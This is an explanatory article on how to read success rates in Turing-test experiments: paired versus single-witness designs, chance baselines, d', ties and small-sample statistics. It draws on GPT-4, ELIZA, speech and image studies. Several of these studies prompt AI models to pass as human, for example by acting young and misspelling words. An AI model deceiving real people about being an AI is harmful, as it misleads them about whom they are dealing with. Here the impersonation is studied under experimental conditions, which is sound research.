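# Success rates in human judgements of machine imitation: what 50% means and how to read results above and below it

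## What is a success rate, and how is it measured?

A Turing test is an experiment in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human being by reading what each of them writes. Researchers also run versions with other material, such as portraits. They usually report the result as a success rate, the percentage of judgements in which people take the machine for a human. If 100 people each chat with a program and 35 of them conclude that a person was typing, the program's success rate is 35%. Researchers use this figure to measure how human-like a machine seems, or how well it could deceive someone, and they usually compare it with 50%, the rate that guessing would give.

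The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (Turing, 1950). A man (A) and a woman (B) sit in one room, and an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y, sits in another. The interrogator questions both, reads typed answers so that their voices don't identify them, and finally declares either "X is A and Y is B" or the reverse. The man tries to bring about the wrong answer. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but the man can also claim to be the woman. A machine then takes the man's part, and the measure is how often the interrogator decides wrongly. Turing asked whether this would happen as often with the machine as with the man.

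### The paired test and the single-witness test

Most modern experiments drop the man and the woman from Turing's game and ask directly who is human. The judge is the person who decides (Turing called this person the interrogator, and some papers use "evaluator"). The witness is the person or machine the judge is assessing.

In a paired test, the judge meets two witnesses, one human and one machine, and must say which is the human. When the witnesses answer live, researchers call it a three-party Turing test. The UC San Diego news release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes one that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with nearly 500 people. Each judge questioned both witnesses at once on a split screen and had to choose after five minutes, or fifteen in a replication. A judge might ask both about the food on campus, get three misspelt words from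 the left and a tidy paragraph from the right, and pick the left. The design also works without conversation. For example, an experimenter can print a person's poem beside a machine's and ask which one the person wrote.

In a single-witness test, the judge sees one witness and says "human" or "machine". The live version, called a two-party Turing test, is easier to run because not every game needs two people online at the same time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used this design on a public website. The site randomly paired each visitor with another person or an AI, and matched the waiting times so that judges could not identify an AI by how quickly it connected. Conversations lasted at most five minutes, with messages of up to 300 characters. The judge then gave a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an optional reason.

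Single-witness and paired tests are easy to confuse because the judge chooses between two answers in both. The psychologist Mark Georgeson warns against this confusion in his teaching notes, *Sensitivity and Bias*, where he describes a choice between two labels for one item as a yes/no experiment "in disguise". A test is paired only if the judge is presented with both a human and a machine. A judge who is inclined to call everything a machine can do so throughout a single-witness test, but in a paired test must still name one of the two as the human.

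### From verdicts to a percentage

For a paired test the formula is:

**success rate = comparisons in which the judge picks the machine as the human ÷ all comparisons**

Suppose judges make 100 paired comparisons and pick the machine as the human in 60 of them. The machine's success rate is then 60%. The judges correctly pick the real human in the other 40, so the humans' share and the judges' accuracy (the share of correct judgements) are both 40%. The machine's success rate and the judges' accuracy always add up to 100%, because every pick for the machine is a mistake.

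For a single-witness test the formula is:

**success rate = verdicts of "human" on machine witnesses ÷ all verdicts on machine witnesses**

Here the human success rate is the share of verdicts on real people that are "human". The human and machine rates need not add up to 100%. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the best version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had a success rate of 49.7% over 855 games. Its prompt, code-named Dragon, contained instructions to act young, blunt and careless about spelling. Human witnesses had a success rate of 66%, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, had one of 22%.

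Accuracy is harder to interpret in this design because a judge can be right in two ways, by calling a machine a machine or by calling a human a human. Averaging the two rates for the Dragon version gives (50.3% + 66%) ÷ 2, or about 58%. Pooling all the games gives a different figure if one kind of witness is much more common than the other. Only 793 of the 4,730 games that Jones and Bergen analysed had a human witness, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have been right in 83% of them. An overall accuracy from a single-witness test can therefore be interpreted only alongside the proportion of human witnesses.

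The answer options also affect the success rate. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people working with online teammates, let participants answer "AI", "Human" or "Not sure". If 100 verdicts on machines were split into 40 "AI", 40 "human" and 20 "not sure", the success rate would be 40% with the "not sure" verdicts included in the total and 50% without them. Both calculations are valid, but they would give readers very different impressions of the result.

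Studies report the success rate under several names. Jones and Bergen call it "success rate" when they define it in 2023, but they also write that a prompt "passed" in 49.7% of games, which is where "pass rate" comes from. The news release on their later work uses "win rate", and also gives the percentage of the time that people "judged" or "selected" a model as human. The 73% it gives for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a success rate in a paired test. Other studies give only the judges' accuracy or a detection rate for machines, which the reader must subtract from 100%. Jones and Bergen do this for an earlier public game, *Human or Not?*, where people recognised a bot 60% of the time, so the bots' success rate was around 40%.

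A percentage is therefore easy to misread unless the reader knows whether it counts how often judges were right or how often they were fooled. "90% in a Turing test" may mean that judges were right 90% of the time, which gives the machine a success rate of 10%, or that the machine's success rate was 90%. Turing predicted that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. That figure is the interrogator's accuracy, and it corresponds to a success rate of at least 30% for the machine.

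### Which is human, and which is better

So far the judge has been asked which output is human. Many experiments instead ask which is better. For example, a reader sees two short stories, one by a person and one by a machine, and picks the more enjoyable one. The success rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the machine's output. Researchers often call this a win rate too, so the term can mean either measurement.

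Identification and preference questions both produce a percentage, but 50% means something different for each. When judges are asked which output is the machine's, 50% means that they were right as often as wrong. Asking which output they prefer has no correct answer, so 50% means only that they chose each output equally often. Of 100 readers, 60 could prefer the machine's story even though only 30 mistake it for the human's.

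### Sensitivity

A single-witness success rate depends both on how well the judges can tell the witnesses apart and on how readily they say "human" to anybody. Psychologists met the same problem in hearing experiments, where one listener reports a faint tone at the slightest hint and another waits to be sure. They use signal detection theory to separate the ability to detect a difference from the readiness to report one. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

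The theory assumes that each witness leaves an impression of humanness, which is a point on the judge's private scale. Humans score higher than machines on average, but both groups vary, so a dull person may score below a lively chatbot. The judge says "human" whenever the impression is above a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the scores within each group. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell humans from machines. Moving the cut-off changes how often the judge says "human" but does not change d'.

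The verdicts are enough to work out the distance, even though nobody can observe the scale. The calculation uses a function, z, that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The point z(p) has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is about 1, and by symmetry z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have a function that calculates z.

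Now suppose a judge says "human" to 84% of humans and to 50% of machines. If 84% of the humans clear the cut-off, it must lie one standard deviation below the human average. If exactly half the machines clear it, it must lie right at the machine average. The two averages are therefore one standard deviation apart, and d' is 1. In general, for a single-witness test:

**d' = z(rate of "human" for humans) − z(rate of "human" for machines)**

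Jones and Bergen's figures give z(66%) − z(49.7%) = 0.41 − (−0.01), or about 0.42, for the Dragon version of GPT-4. For ELIZA, the same calculation gives 0.41 − (−0.77), or about 1.18. So the judges could tell Dragon from real people to some extent, even though its success rate was almost exactly 50%.

Unlike the success rate, d' stays the same when judges only become more suspicious. If the same judges raised their cut-off for answering "human" by half a standard deviation, the rate of "human" for humans would drop from 66% to about 47% and Dragon's success rate from 50% to about 31%, but d' would still be 0.42. A reader who saw only the second pair of rates might think the model had got much worse. Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Georgeson compares imaginary doctors, who get 80% of X-rays right whether or not there is a tumour, with an imaginary machine that gets 98% right when there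 is one and 62% when there is not. Both average 80%, but the doctors' d' is 1.68 and the machine's is 2.36. The machine separates the two kinds of X-ray better, but its average is no higher because it reports tumours too readily.

Some papers instead treat "AI" as the thing to detect. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) does this for faces, using sessions of ten real and ten AI-generated portraits. Its hit rate is the share of AI portraits that a viewer calls AI, which is 100% minus the success rate. Its false-alarm rate is the share of real photographs that the viewer calls AI. d' is the same under either convention because z(1 − p) = −z(p).

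The formula breaks down when a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is infinite at both values, and a sharp viewer can easily spot all ten fakes. The usual correction is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, which turns ten out of ten into 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95%. With so few trials per person, the correction is not negligible.

In a paired test the judge has two impressions and picks the higher one. The gap between them averages d', but it also carries the scatter of both witnesses, and two independent scatters of equal size combine to one that is √2, or about 1.41, times as wide. To get back to the same unit one has to multiply by √2:

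**d' = √2 × z(accuracy)**

The measure d' puts single-witness and paired tests on one scale, at least in principle. ELIZA had a success rate of about 23% in the later paired test, so judges were right about 77% of the time. That gives a d' of about 1.04 (√2 × z(77%)), close to the 1.18 from the single-witness test, although the participants and rules were different. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports a d' of 0.77 for human judges assessing responses from OpenAI's GPT-5 in one task and 0.27 in another. By the paired formula, those values correspond to accuracies of about 71% and 58%.

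The conversion makes assumptions that people do not always meet. Stanislaw and Todorov write that d' is free of bias only if both groups follow bell curves of the same width, which cannot be tested with a single pair of rates. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, adds that people in paired tasks often favour one position, such as whichever item comes second. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, writes that the factor of √2 works well when people detect a faint signal but sometimes fails when they discriminate between two things, as a judge of humans and machines does. It is therefore best to compare d' values from the same design.

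d' can also be negative. In the example of the 60 picks out of 100, accuracy is 40% and d' is √2 × z(40%), or about −0.36. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to people mixing up the response keys, which is reasonable when the task is detecting faint tones. In imitation tests, judges may also notice a real difference between the witnesses and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

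## Why is 50% the chance baseline, and when is it the wrong one?

Researchers compare success rates with 50% because a perfect imitator would score that in a paired test. The figure follows from the test's design, however good the judges are. Many of the best-known success rates come from single-witness tests, which have no such baseline, but people compare those with 50% too.

### Where the 50% comes from

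Suppose a judge asks two witnesses what they did at the weekend. One answers "slept mostly" and the other "went to my cousin's wedding, cried twice". One witness is a person, and the other is a machine that imitates people perfectly, meaning it gives every possible answer exactly as often as people do. If 3% of people say they mostly slept and 0.1% say they cried at a cousin's wedding, the machine gives those answers 3% and 0.1% of the time too.

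The judge could have received this pair of answers in two ways. Either the person slept and the machine invented the wedding, or the person went to the wedding and the machine claimed to have slept. Each has a probability of 3% × 0.1%, so whichever answer the judge picks, it is the machine's half the time.

To put this generally, let p(x) be the probability that a person gives the answer x, and q(x) the probability that the machine does. When the judge sees answers x and y, the two possibilities have probabilities p(x)q(y) and q(x)p(y). For a perfect imitator q is the same as p, so both come to p(x)p(y). This is true of every pair of answers, and therefore:

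**success rate of a perfect imitator in a paired test = 1/2**

If the imitation is indistinguishable from the original, judges will average 50% whatever method they use. An expert who hunts for odd phrasing will do no better than someone who always picks the shorter answer or tosses a coin. For this to be true in a live test, the imitation has to be indistinguishable on every question the judge might ask, including follow-ups.

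The experimenter also has to randomise where each witness appears, because people often favour one position. If the human always sat on the left and judges picked the left witness as the human 60% of the time out of habit, a perfect imitator would score only 40%. With random seating, the machine gets the favoured side in half the games, and its average score returns to 50%.

Two humans who play against each other also win half the time on average, since every game has one winner and one loser, but a chatty person might win 70% of such games and a terse one 30%. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, quotes Hayes and Ford's 1995 objection that if one of the players must always be judged a machine, half of humanity would fail a test of being human. A single lost game is little evidence about the loser, but the objection does apply to somebody who lost 70% of a thousand games. Kabbach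 replies that the test measures how normal a witness seems to other people, and that a human can fail it.

*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) uses the same reasoning when it says that a machine's best performance should not exceed 50%. This is right about imitation in a paired test, because nothing can resemble people more closely than people resemble each other. But a machine can still score above 50%, as GPT-4.5 did with 73%. The 50% limit also does not apply to single-witness tests, such as the one in which GPT-4 scored 54%, a result the same paper discusses.

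### What a perfect imitator scores in a single-witness test

When the judge meets only one witness, "human" verdicts are not in short supply. The judge can give them to everybody or to nobody. If a machine's answers have the same distribution as people's, judges will call it human exactly as often as they call people human, so:

**success rate of a perfect imitator in a single-witness test = human success rate**

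The human success rate can differ from 50% because it depends on how suspicious the judges are, how good they think machines have become and how many machines they expect to meet. In their 2023 experiment, Jones and Bergen found that judges leaned towards answering "AI", and suggested that they may have assumed few humans were online or hated being fooled. They also removed 2,104 games in which the judge had met an AI in each of the last three games, because players' comments suggested that such a run made them expect another AI. If judges became so wary that they judged only 40% of real people to be human, a perfect imitator would also score 40%, and a machine that scored 50% would be doing better than the humans.

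Guessing doesn't necessarily give 50% either. A judge who can't tell humans from machines might toss a coin, which would give every kind of witness 50%. But if the judge thinks most witnesses are machines, they might sensibly answer "AI" every time, which would give every kind of witness 0%.

The conclusions of Jones and Bergen's two single-witness experiments depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In the 2023 experiment, they tested 45 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 49.7% with the Dragon prompt. Dragon's rate was above 30%, statistically indistinguishable from 50%, and far below the 66% that humans scored. They considered all three figures as possible pass marks and called the result ambiguous.

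Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran a more controlled version. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. A fifth of the participants were human witnesses, told to persuade the judge that they were human. The rest were judges, each paired at random with a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 (an older OpenAI model) or ELIZA. Each person played one game of up to five minutes. GPT-4 used a lightly edited version of the Dragon prompt, and the software delayed its messages according to their length so that it would not type faster than a human could.

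GPT-4 had a success rate of 54%, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and humans 67%. This time Jones and Bergen took 50% as the pass mark, reasoning that it means judges are no better than chance at identifying machines. GPT-4's rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's was clearly below it, so they concluded that GPT-4 had passed.

The paper's title claims more than the data support. Judges said "human" for 67% of the humans and 54% of the GPT-4 witnesses, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). As a group, then, the judges did distinguish GPT-4 from people, though not by much. A 50% pass mark misses this difference because it uses only the games with machines. Judges correctly answered "AI" in 46% of GPT-4 games, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they gave the same answer for only 33% of real people.

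### Converting to a paired test

How would GPT-4 have done if each judge had compared it directly with a person? The measure d' from the previous section gives an estimate. The first step is to work out how far apart the humans and GPT-4 were on the judges' scale:

d' = z(67%) − z(54%) = 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34

In a paired test, d' is √2 × z(accuracy), so a d' of 0.34 gives a z(accuracy) of 0.34 ÷ 1.41, or 0.24. About 59.5% of the standard bell curve lies to the left of 0.24, so judges would pick the right witness about 59.5% of the time, and the machine would succeed about 40% of the time. The same machine and judges would therefore produce a success rate slightly above 50% in one design and well below 50% in the other.

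This calculation again assumes bell curves of equal width. It also treats all the judges as one person, although each gave only one verdict and they surely had different cut-offs. Those differences make d' look smaller than it would be for a typical judge, so the true paired rate could be lower than 40%. The figure is best used as a rough guide to which side of 50% GPT-4 was on.

A simpler correction works with accuracy. If half the witnesses are human, then:

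**accuracy = 1/2 + (human success rate − machine success rate) ÷ 2**

This is exactly 50% whenever the machine and the humans score the same, whether that score is 40% or 87%. For GPT-4 in 2024, it is 50% + 6.5%, or 56.5%. The paired figure of 59.5% is a little higher because a judge who sees both witnesses has more information.

Computer scientists define success this way when they want a formal test. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) lets any program imitate any other, with the imitated program as the judge. The judge talks to a single witness, which is equally likely to be another copy of the judge or the imitator. The imitator passes if the judge is right with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin chosen beforehand. Mitropolsky and colleagues call the excess over 1/2 the "distinguishing advantage",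 so the baseline on their scale is zero. GPT-4's judges would have had an advantage of 0.065. The even mix of witnesses is essential because it stops a judge from scoring well by always giving the same answer.

### Human success rates in other experiments

The human success rate varies a good deal between experiments. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports on an online game that over 1.5 million people played in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with another player or a bot, then guessed which it was. Messages could be up to 100 characters long, and players had 20 seconds to write each one. The bots ran on several language models and had invented names, jobs and personalities. Some left the chat if the player was offensive.

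Players correctly identified 73% of the humans and 60% of the bots. Jannai and colleagues describe the 60% as "not much higher than chance". It is more telling that players judged bots to be human only 40% of the time, far less than the 73% for actual humans. The gap would probably have been wider if everyone had tried to seem human. Many players pretended to be bots for fun, which lowered the human rate and made it easier for a machine to match.

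Across 2,968 judgements in the speech test in *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), listeners called real people human 86.7% of the time in English and 70.0% in Chinese. The researchers recorded volunteers talking with nine speech-to-speech systems, which take spoken input and reply in speech, and collected similar conversations between humans. Online listeners heard recordings of 20 to 60 seconds and decided whether the second speaker was human or a machine, but they could not ask questions. They called none of the nine systems human more than 31% of the time in either language.

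Li and colleagues also use 50% as the threshold above which listeners cannot tell a system from a person. This doesn't affect their conclusion, since every system scored far below it. But a future system that scored exactly 50% in both languages would, by the same conversion as before, have a paired success rate of about 22% in English and 35% in Chinese. Listeners would still tell it from a human most of the time, and more easily in English.

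The table converts the main results from all these experiments. For the speech test, it uses the best of the nine systems in each language.

| Experiment | Machine | Machine success rate | Human success rate | d' | Estimated paired success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2023 | GPT-4 (Dragon) | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 38% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 40% |
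| Jannai and colleagues | Various bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 | 27% |
| Li and colleagues, English | Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 86.7% | 1.61 | 13% |
| Li and colleagues, Chinese | GPT-4o | 23.0% | 70.0% | 1.26 | 19% |

In the speech results, Kimi-K1.5 has the higher success rate, but GPT-4o came closer to the rate for real people speaking the same language, because listeners to the Chinese recordings were more doubtful about all speakers, including the real people.

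The human success rate is arguably too harsh a standard for comparing skill at pretending. Jones and Bergen point out that the machine has to deceive the judge, while a human witness only has to be honest. This difference doesn't make the standard unfair if the aim is to find out whether people can tell a machine from a person, because the machine's harder job is part of that question. Turing's original game avoids this difference because the human whom the machine replaces is also pretending.

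### Turing's two criteria

Turing gave two standards in 1950, and neither is 50%. One is whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays the man's part as when a man does. The baseline is then the man's success rate at passing for a woman, which somebody would have to measure. It is probably below 50%, because the woman can tell the truth and the man has to make things up. If men fooled the interrogator in 35% of games, a machine that also did so in 35% would have done as well as a man.

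This criterion is fair to the machine, but Jones and Bergen note that the interrogator in such a game is looking for a man and may not know that a machine could be playing. An interrogator who doesn't suspect a machine won't ask the questions that would expose one.

The other standard is Turing's forecast that in about fifty years interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time. He introduced it with the words "I believe", as a prediction about the progress of computers. A machine could meet this standard and still be noticeably different from a human, since a perfect imitator would bring the figure down to 50%. Kabbach suggests that Turing chose 70% to be challenging enough for the machines of the day, and Jones and Bergen call the figure arbitrary as a benchmark.

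In a 1952 BBC discussion, which Kabbach quotes, Turing described a later version of the game in which the machine had to fool "a considerable proportion" of a jury of people who were not experts on machines. He gave no percentage. He wanted the jury to meet a real man from time to time, so that its members could not say "It must be a machine" without thinking. That is a single-witness test with human witnesses mixed in, and it would have supplied a human success rate to compare with the machine's.

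### What the 30% reading led to

Later writers nevertheless turned the forecast into a pass mark of 30%. Its most famous use was in a contest at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. According to the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute keyboard conversations. Thirty judges each took part in five rounds, talking to a human and a machine at the same time in each. Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old boy, convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and the university announced that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time.

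Eugene Goostman's 33% was 10 judges out of 30, according to Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Nine would have been exactly 30%, so the milestone depended on one judge. Experts in artificial intelligence disputed it straight away. An article in The Conversation compared the 30% rule with Turing's original question, under which the machine wins if the interrogator is wrong as often as with a human player. Two thirds of the judges were not fooled, so it is hard to say that the program was indistinguishable from a human. Even ELIZA later scored about 23% in a paired test, and nobody claimed a milestone. The persona may also have helped Goostman. Jannai and colleagues mention the criticism that a young, non-native speaker is forgiven for bad grammar and gaps in knowledge.

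A decade later, Jannai and colleagues still used the 70% figure. They compared it with the overall accuracy in their game, which was 68%, and wrote that Turing's forecast had been "partially borne out". They acknowledged that their chats were shorter than five minutes. A bigger difficulty is that overall accuracy depends on the mix of partners. Players were right about 73% of humans and 60% of bots, so an overall figure of 68% implies that about 62% of the partners were human. If 80% had been human, the same accuracy with each type of partner would have produced an overall score just over 70%, and the forecast would have seemed to fail.

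Whether a machine passes can depend on whether the threshold is 50% or 70%. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) showed 46 Polish master's students five pairs of pictures, each with one image by a human artist and one from DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, and asked which was the AI's. Gajewska tested every result against both thresholds. For one pair, DALL-E 2's picture of an astronaut on a horse and a painting by Alan Bean, 65.2% of the students chose correctly. The machine failed by the 50% standard, because the students did significantly better than chance, but passed by the 70% standard, because their score was below 70%.

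Across all five pairs, the students were right 75.2% of the time, so the machine's success rate was 24.8%. Gajewska still concludes that the machine deceived the judges at least 30% of the time, apparently because 75.2% was not significantly higher than 70%. But with so few judges and pictures, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the machine reached 30%.

The students also judged three pictures one at a time, with an overall accuracy of 46.4%, which Gajewska reads as no better than guessing. Two of the three pictures were AI-generated, so a student who answered "AI" every time would have been right 67% of the time. The proper baseline would be the human success rate, meaning how often human pictures are judged to be human work. This part included only one human picture, by the artist Mike Winkelmann, and half the students took it for AI. One picture is too few to set a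 human success rate. The results for the two AI pictures, which 33% and 78% of the students took for human work, suggest how much that rate could have changed with a different human picture.

### More than two options

The 50% baseline also depends on having only two options. With k options, one of them human, a judge with no information picks the human one 1/k of the time. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and kept the model's first four answers to each. Participants tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five, so chance was 20%.

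The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs 48%. Both rates are about two and a half times the chance rate of 20%, though someone used to paired tests might mistake them for guessing. The experts still fell well short of the 80% the researchers had expected. Ordinary participants averaged 1.20 correct answers out of 5, or 24%, which is close to chance.

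The model's success rate is even easier to misread. The experts mistook one of the model's answers for Dennett's 49% of the time, but random guessing would have led them to do so 80% of the time, because four of the five answers came from the model.

### Ties and undecided answers

Some experiments let judges declare a tie, especially when the question is which output is better. Suppose that the two sources are equally good and that judges call a tie in a share t of the comparisons. The machine wins half of what remains, or (1 − t)/2. If the researchers count only outright wins, this is the baseline, and it is below 50%. If they add the ties to the machine's side and report "win or tie", as in GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI models' work with that of professionals, the baseline becomes:

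**t + (1 − t)/2 = (1 + t)/2**

If 30% of comparisons are ties, a machine that is equal in quality to the humans will have a "win or tie" rate of 65%. A machine that wins 33% of the comparisons, ties 30% and loses 37% has a rate of 63%, which looks like a comfortable lead over the humans even though it lost more often than it won. To restore a baseline of 50%, one can count each tie as half a win, which gives this machine 48%, or leave the ties out, which gives it 47% (33 ÷ 70).

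Researchers can treat "don't know" answers in an identification test in the same way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports how well people recognised news articles of about 500 words that the model had written. It calculates accuracy by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of answers that were not neutral, which gives 52% for the largest model. About 10.6% of the answers were neutral. With those included in the total, people were right 46.5% of the time and wrong about 43% of the time, so the 46.5% does not mean they did worse than guessing.

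## How many judgements does it take to show that a rate is 50%?

The success rate in an experiment is only an estimate of the machine's true rate, the rate it would have over an unlimited number of judgements. In a paired test of ten games, a perfect imitator will win seven or more, or three or fewer, about a third of the time. A poor imitator can also score 50% by luck. So showing that a machine's true rate is close to 50% takes many more judgements than most people expect.

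### The problem with finding no difference

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford write that psychology students learn early "never to design an experiment to detect nothing". Hayes and Ford call this mistake "confirming the null hypothesis". The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference, which in a paired test means that judges pick the machine exactly half the time. An experiment can provide evidence against this assumption, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. There may have been too few judges, or they may have asked the wrong questions.

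Hayes and Ford also object that the imitation game cannot measure partial progress because it can test only for complete success. This is a fair criticism of a pass mark, but the success rate itself can show how far GPT-4 is ahead of ELIZA. The problem arises when researchers use a significance test to turn the rate into a pass or a fail.

In a significance test, researchers assume that the true rate is 50% and calculate the probability of a result at least as far from 50% as theirs. If this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%, they call the difference significant. Otherwise, they can say only that the data would not be surprising if the true rate were 50%. Many nevertheless conclude that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

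A pass mark of "not significantly different from 50%" is easier for a machine to meet in a small study. Suppose five judges play one paired game each and all five correctly pick the human. If they were guessing, all five would be right or all five would be wrong about 6% of the time (2 in 32), which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The machine therefore passes, even though it fooled none of the judges.

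Some published studies are almost this small. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people do better than chance, and three of those 17 studies had six to eight raters. In the smallest, six athletes and coaches judged training plans for a half-marathon and were right 67% of the time. With six people, that result is compatible with both guessing and a true accuracy of almost 90%.

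### The Finnish test

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) used this kind of pass mark in a Turing test in Finnish. They expected the machine to fail because models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. Earlier research had also found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had trouble passing as members of the majority.

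Thirty-six people completed the experiment online in May 2026, each judging one game while serving as the human witness in another. In each round, the judge typed a question, saw answers from a person and from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 together, and chose the one that seemed human, giving a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 4. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than the usual five minutes.

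The researchers didn't want the result to depend on their own skill at writing prompts, so they described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the prompt. The prompt it produced described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes briefly, hesitates and sometimes forgets details. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could write one of similar length. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model.

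They measured accuracy with the identification ratio, counting any verdict with the lowest confidence rating as undecided:

**identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)**

The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, −1 if every verdict is wrong and 0 at chance. Under the preregistered analysis plan, the model would pass if the ratio for the final verdicts did not differ significantly from zero. Seventeen final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16) ÷ 36, or 0.03. The p-value was 0.87, so the model passed.

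A confidence interval shows how much this result leaves open. Among the 33 decided verdicts, the machine's success rate was 16 ÷ 33, or 48.5%. The standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed rate and the true one, is:

**standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.485 × 0.515 ÷ 33) = 8.7 percentage points**

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 31% to 66%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives about 32% to 65%.

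This interval rules out a rate as low as ELIZA's 23% in a paired test. But judges would pick the right witness about two times in three at the bottom of the interval, and would pick the machine almost that often at the top. The interval also includes the 40% estimated earlier for GPT-4, which judges could tell from people. A machine with a true rate of 40% would pass a test of this size more than four times in five.

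The reasons that judges gave also suggest that the two witnesses were not identical. Over all 178 rounds, the identification ratio was −0.02. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the rounds by the kind of evidence the judge had relied on:

| Evidence the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typos | 58 | −0.35 |
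| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical presence and surroundings | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language were wrong much more often than right, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and the model wrote it too. Judges mentioned this cue in 23 rounds and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In the 120 rounds where judges did not rely on language, the ratio was about 0.13. The overall average was close to zero partly because errors in the language rounds cancelled out successes in the others. Judges who knew that a chatbot can write colloquially would probably have done better.

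These figures are less certain than they look in the table. The two researchers initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the rounds, and the 0.29 for technical evidence narrowly missed statistical significance. The judges also chose their own approach, so those who asked technical questions may have been better judges anyway.

### Failing is easier to show than passing

Ten games can be enough to show that judges can identify a machine. Restrepo Echavarría (2025) ran ten paired games with ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and the judges identified the machine in nine. If they had been guessing at random, all 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers would have been equally likely. Ten of those sequences have exactly nine right answers and one has all ten, so the chance of nine or more is 11 ÷ 1,024, or about 1.1%.

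*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* gives 0.98%, the probability of exactly nine correct judgements in ten if the true rate is 50%, and argues that ten games are too few for a definitive conclusion. The result is enough to reject a true rate of 50%, since the 95% interval for the machine's success rate is about 2% to 40%. It doesn't show whether the machine would do better with a different prompt, and the choice of prompt made a great difference to GPT-4's success rate in 2023. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes Restrepo Echavarría's broader conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test.

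No result from ten games could have shown that the machine was indistinguishable from a human. The most favourable result would have been five wins and five losses, and the interval for that is 24% to 76%. If the machine had won nine games, the judges would have been telling the witnesses apart but choosing the wrong one. Researchers only have to rule out 50% to show that a machine fails, but to show that it is indistinguishable they have to rule out every rate clearly above or below 50%.

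### How an equivalence test works

No finite experiment can prove that the true rate is exactly 50%, because a rate of 50.1% would produce almost identical data. Researchers can, however, use an equivalence test to show that the rate is close to 50%. Lakens describes the standard version, called "two one-sided tests". It originated in drug research, where a company might want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The steps for a paired test are as follows.

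1. Choose a margin, which is the largest departure from 50% that would be too small to matter. With a margin of 5 points, any true rate between 45% and 55% counts as equivalent to 50%. Researchers should do this before they collect the data, as *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends, because otherwise they could pick a margin that fits their result.
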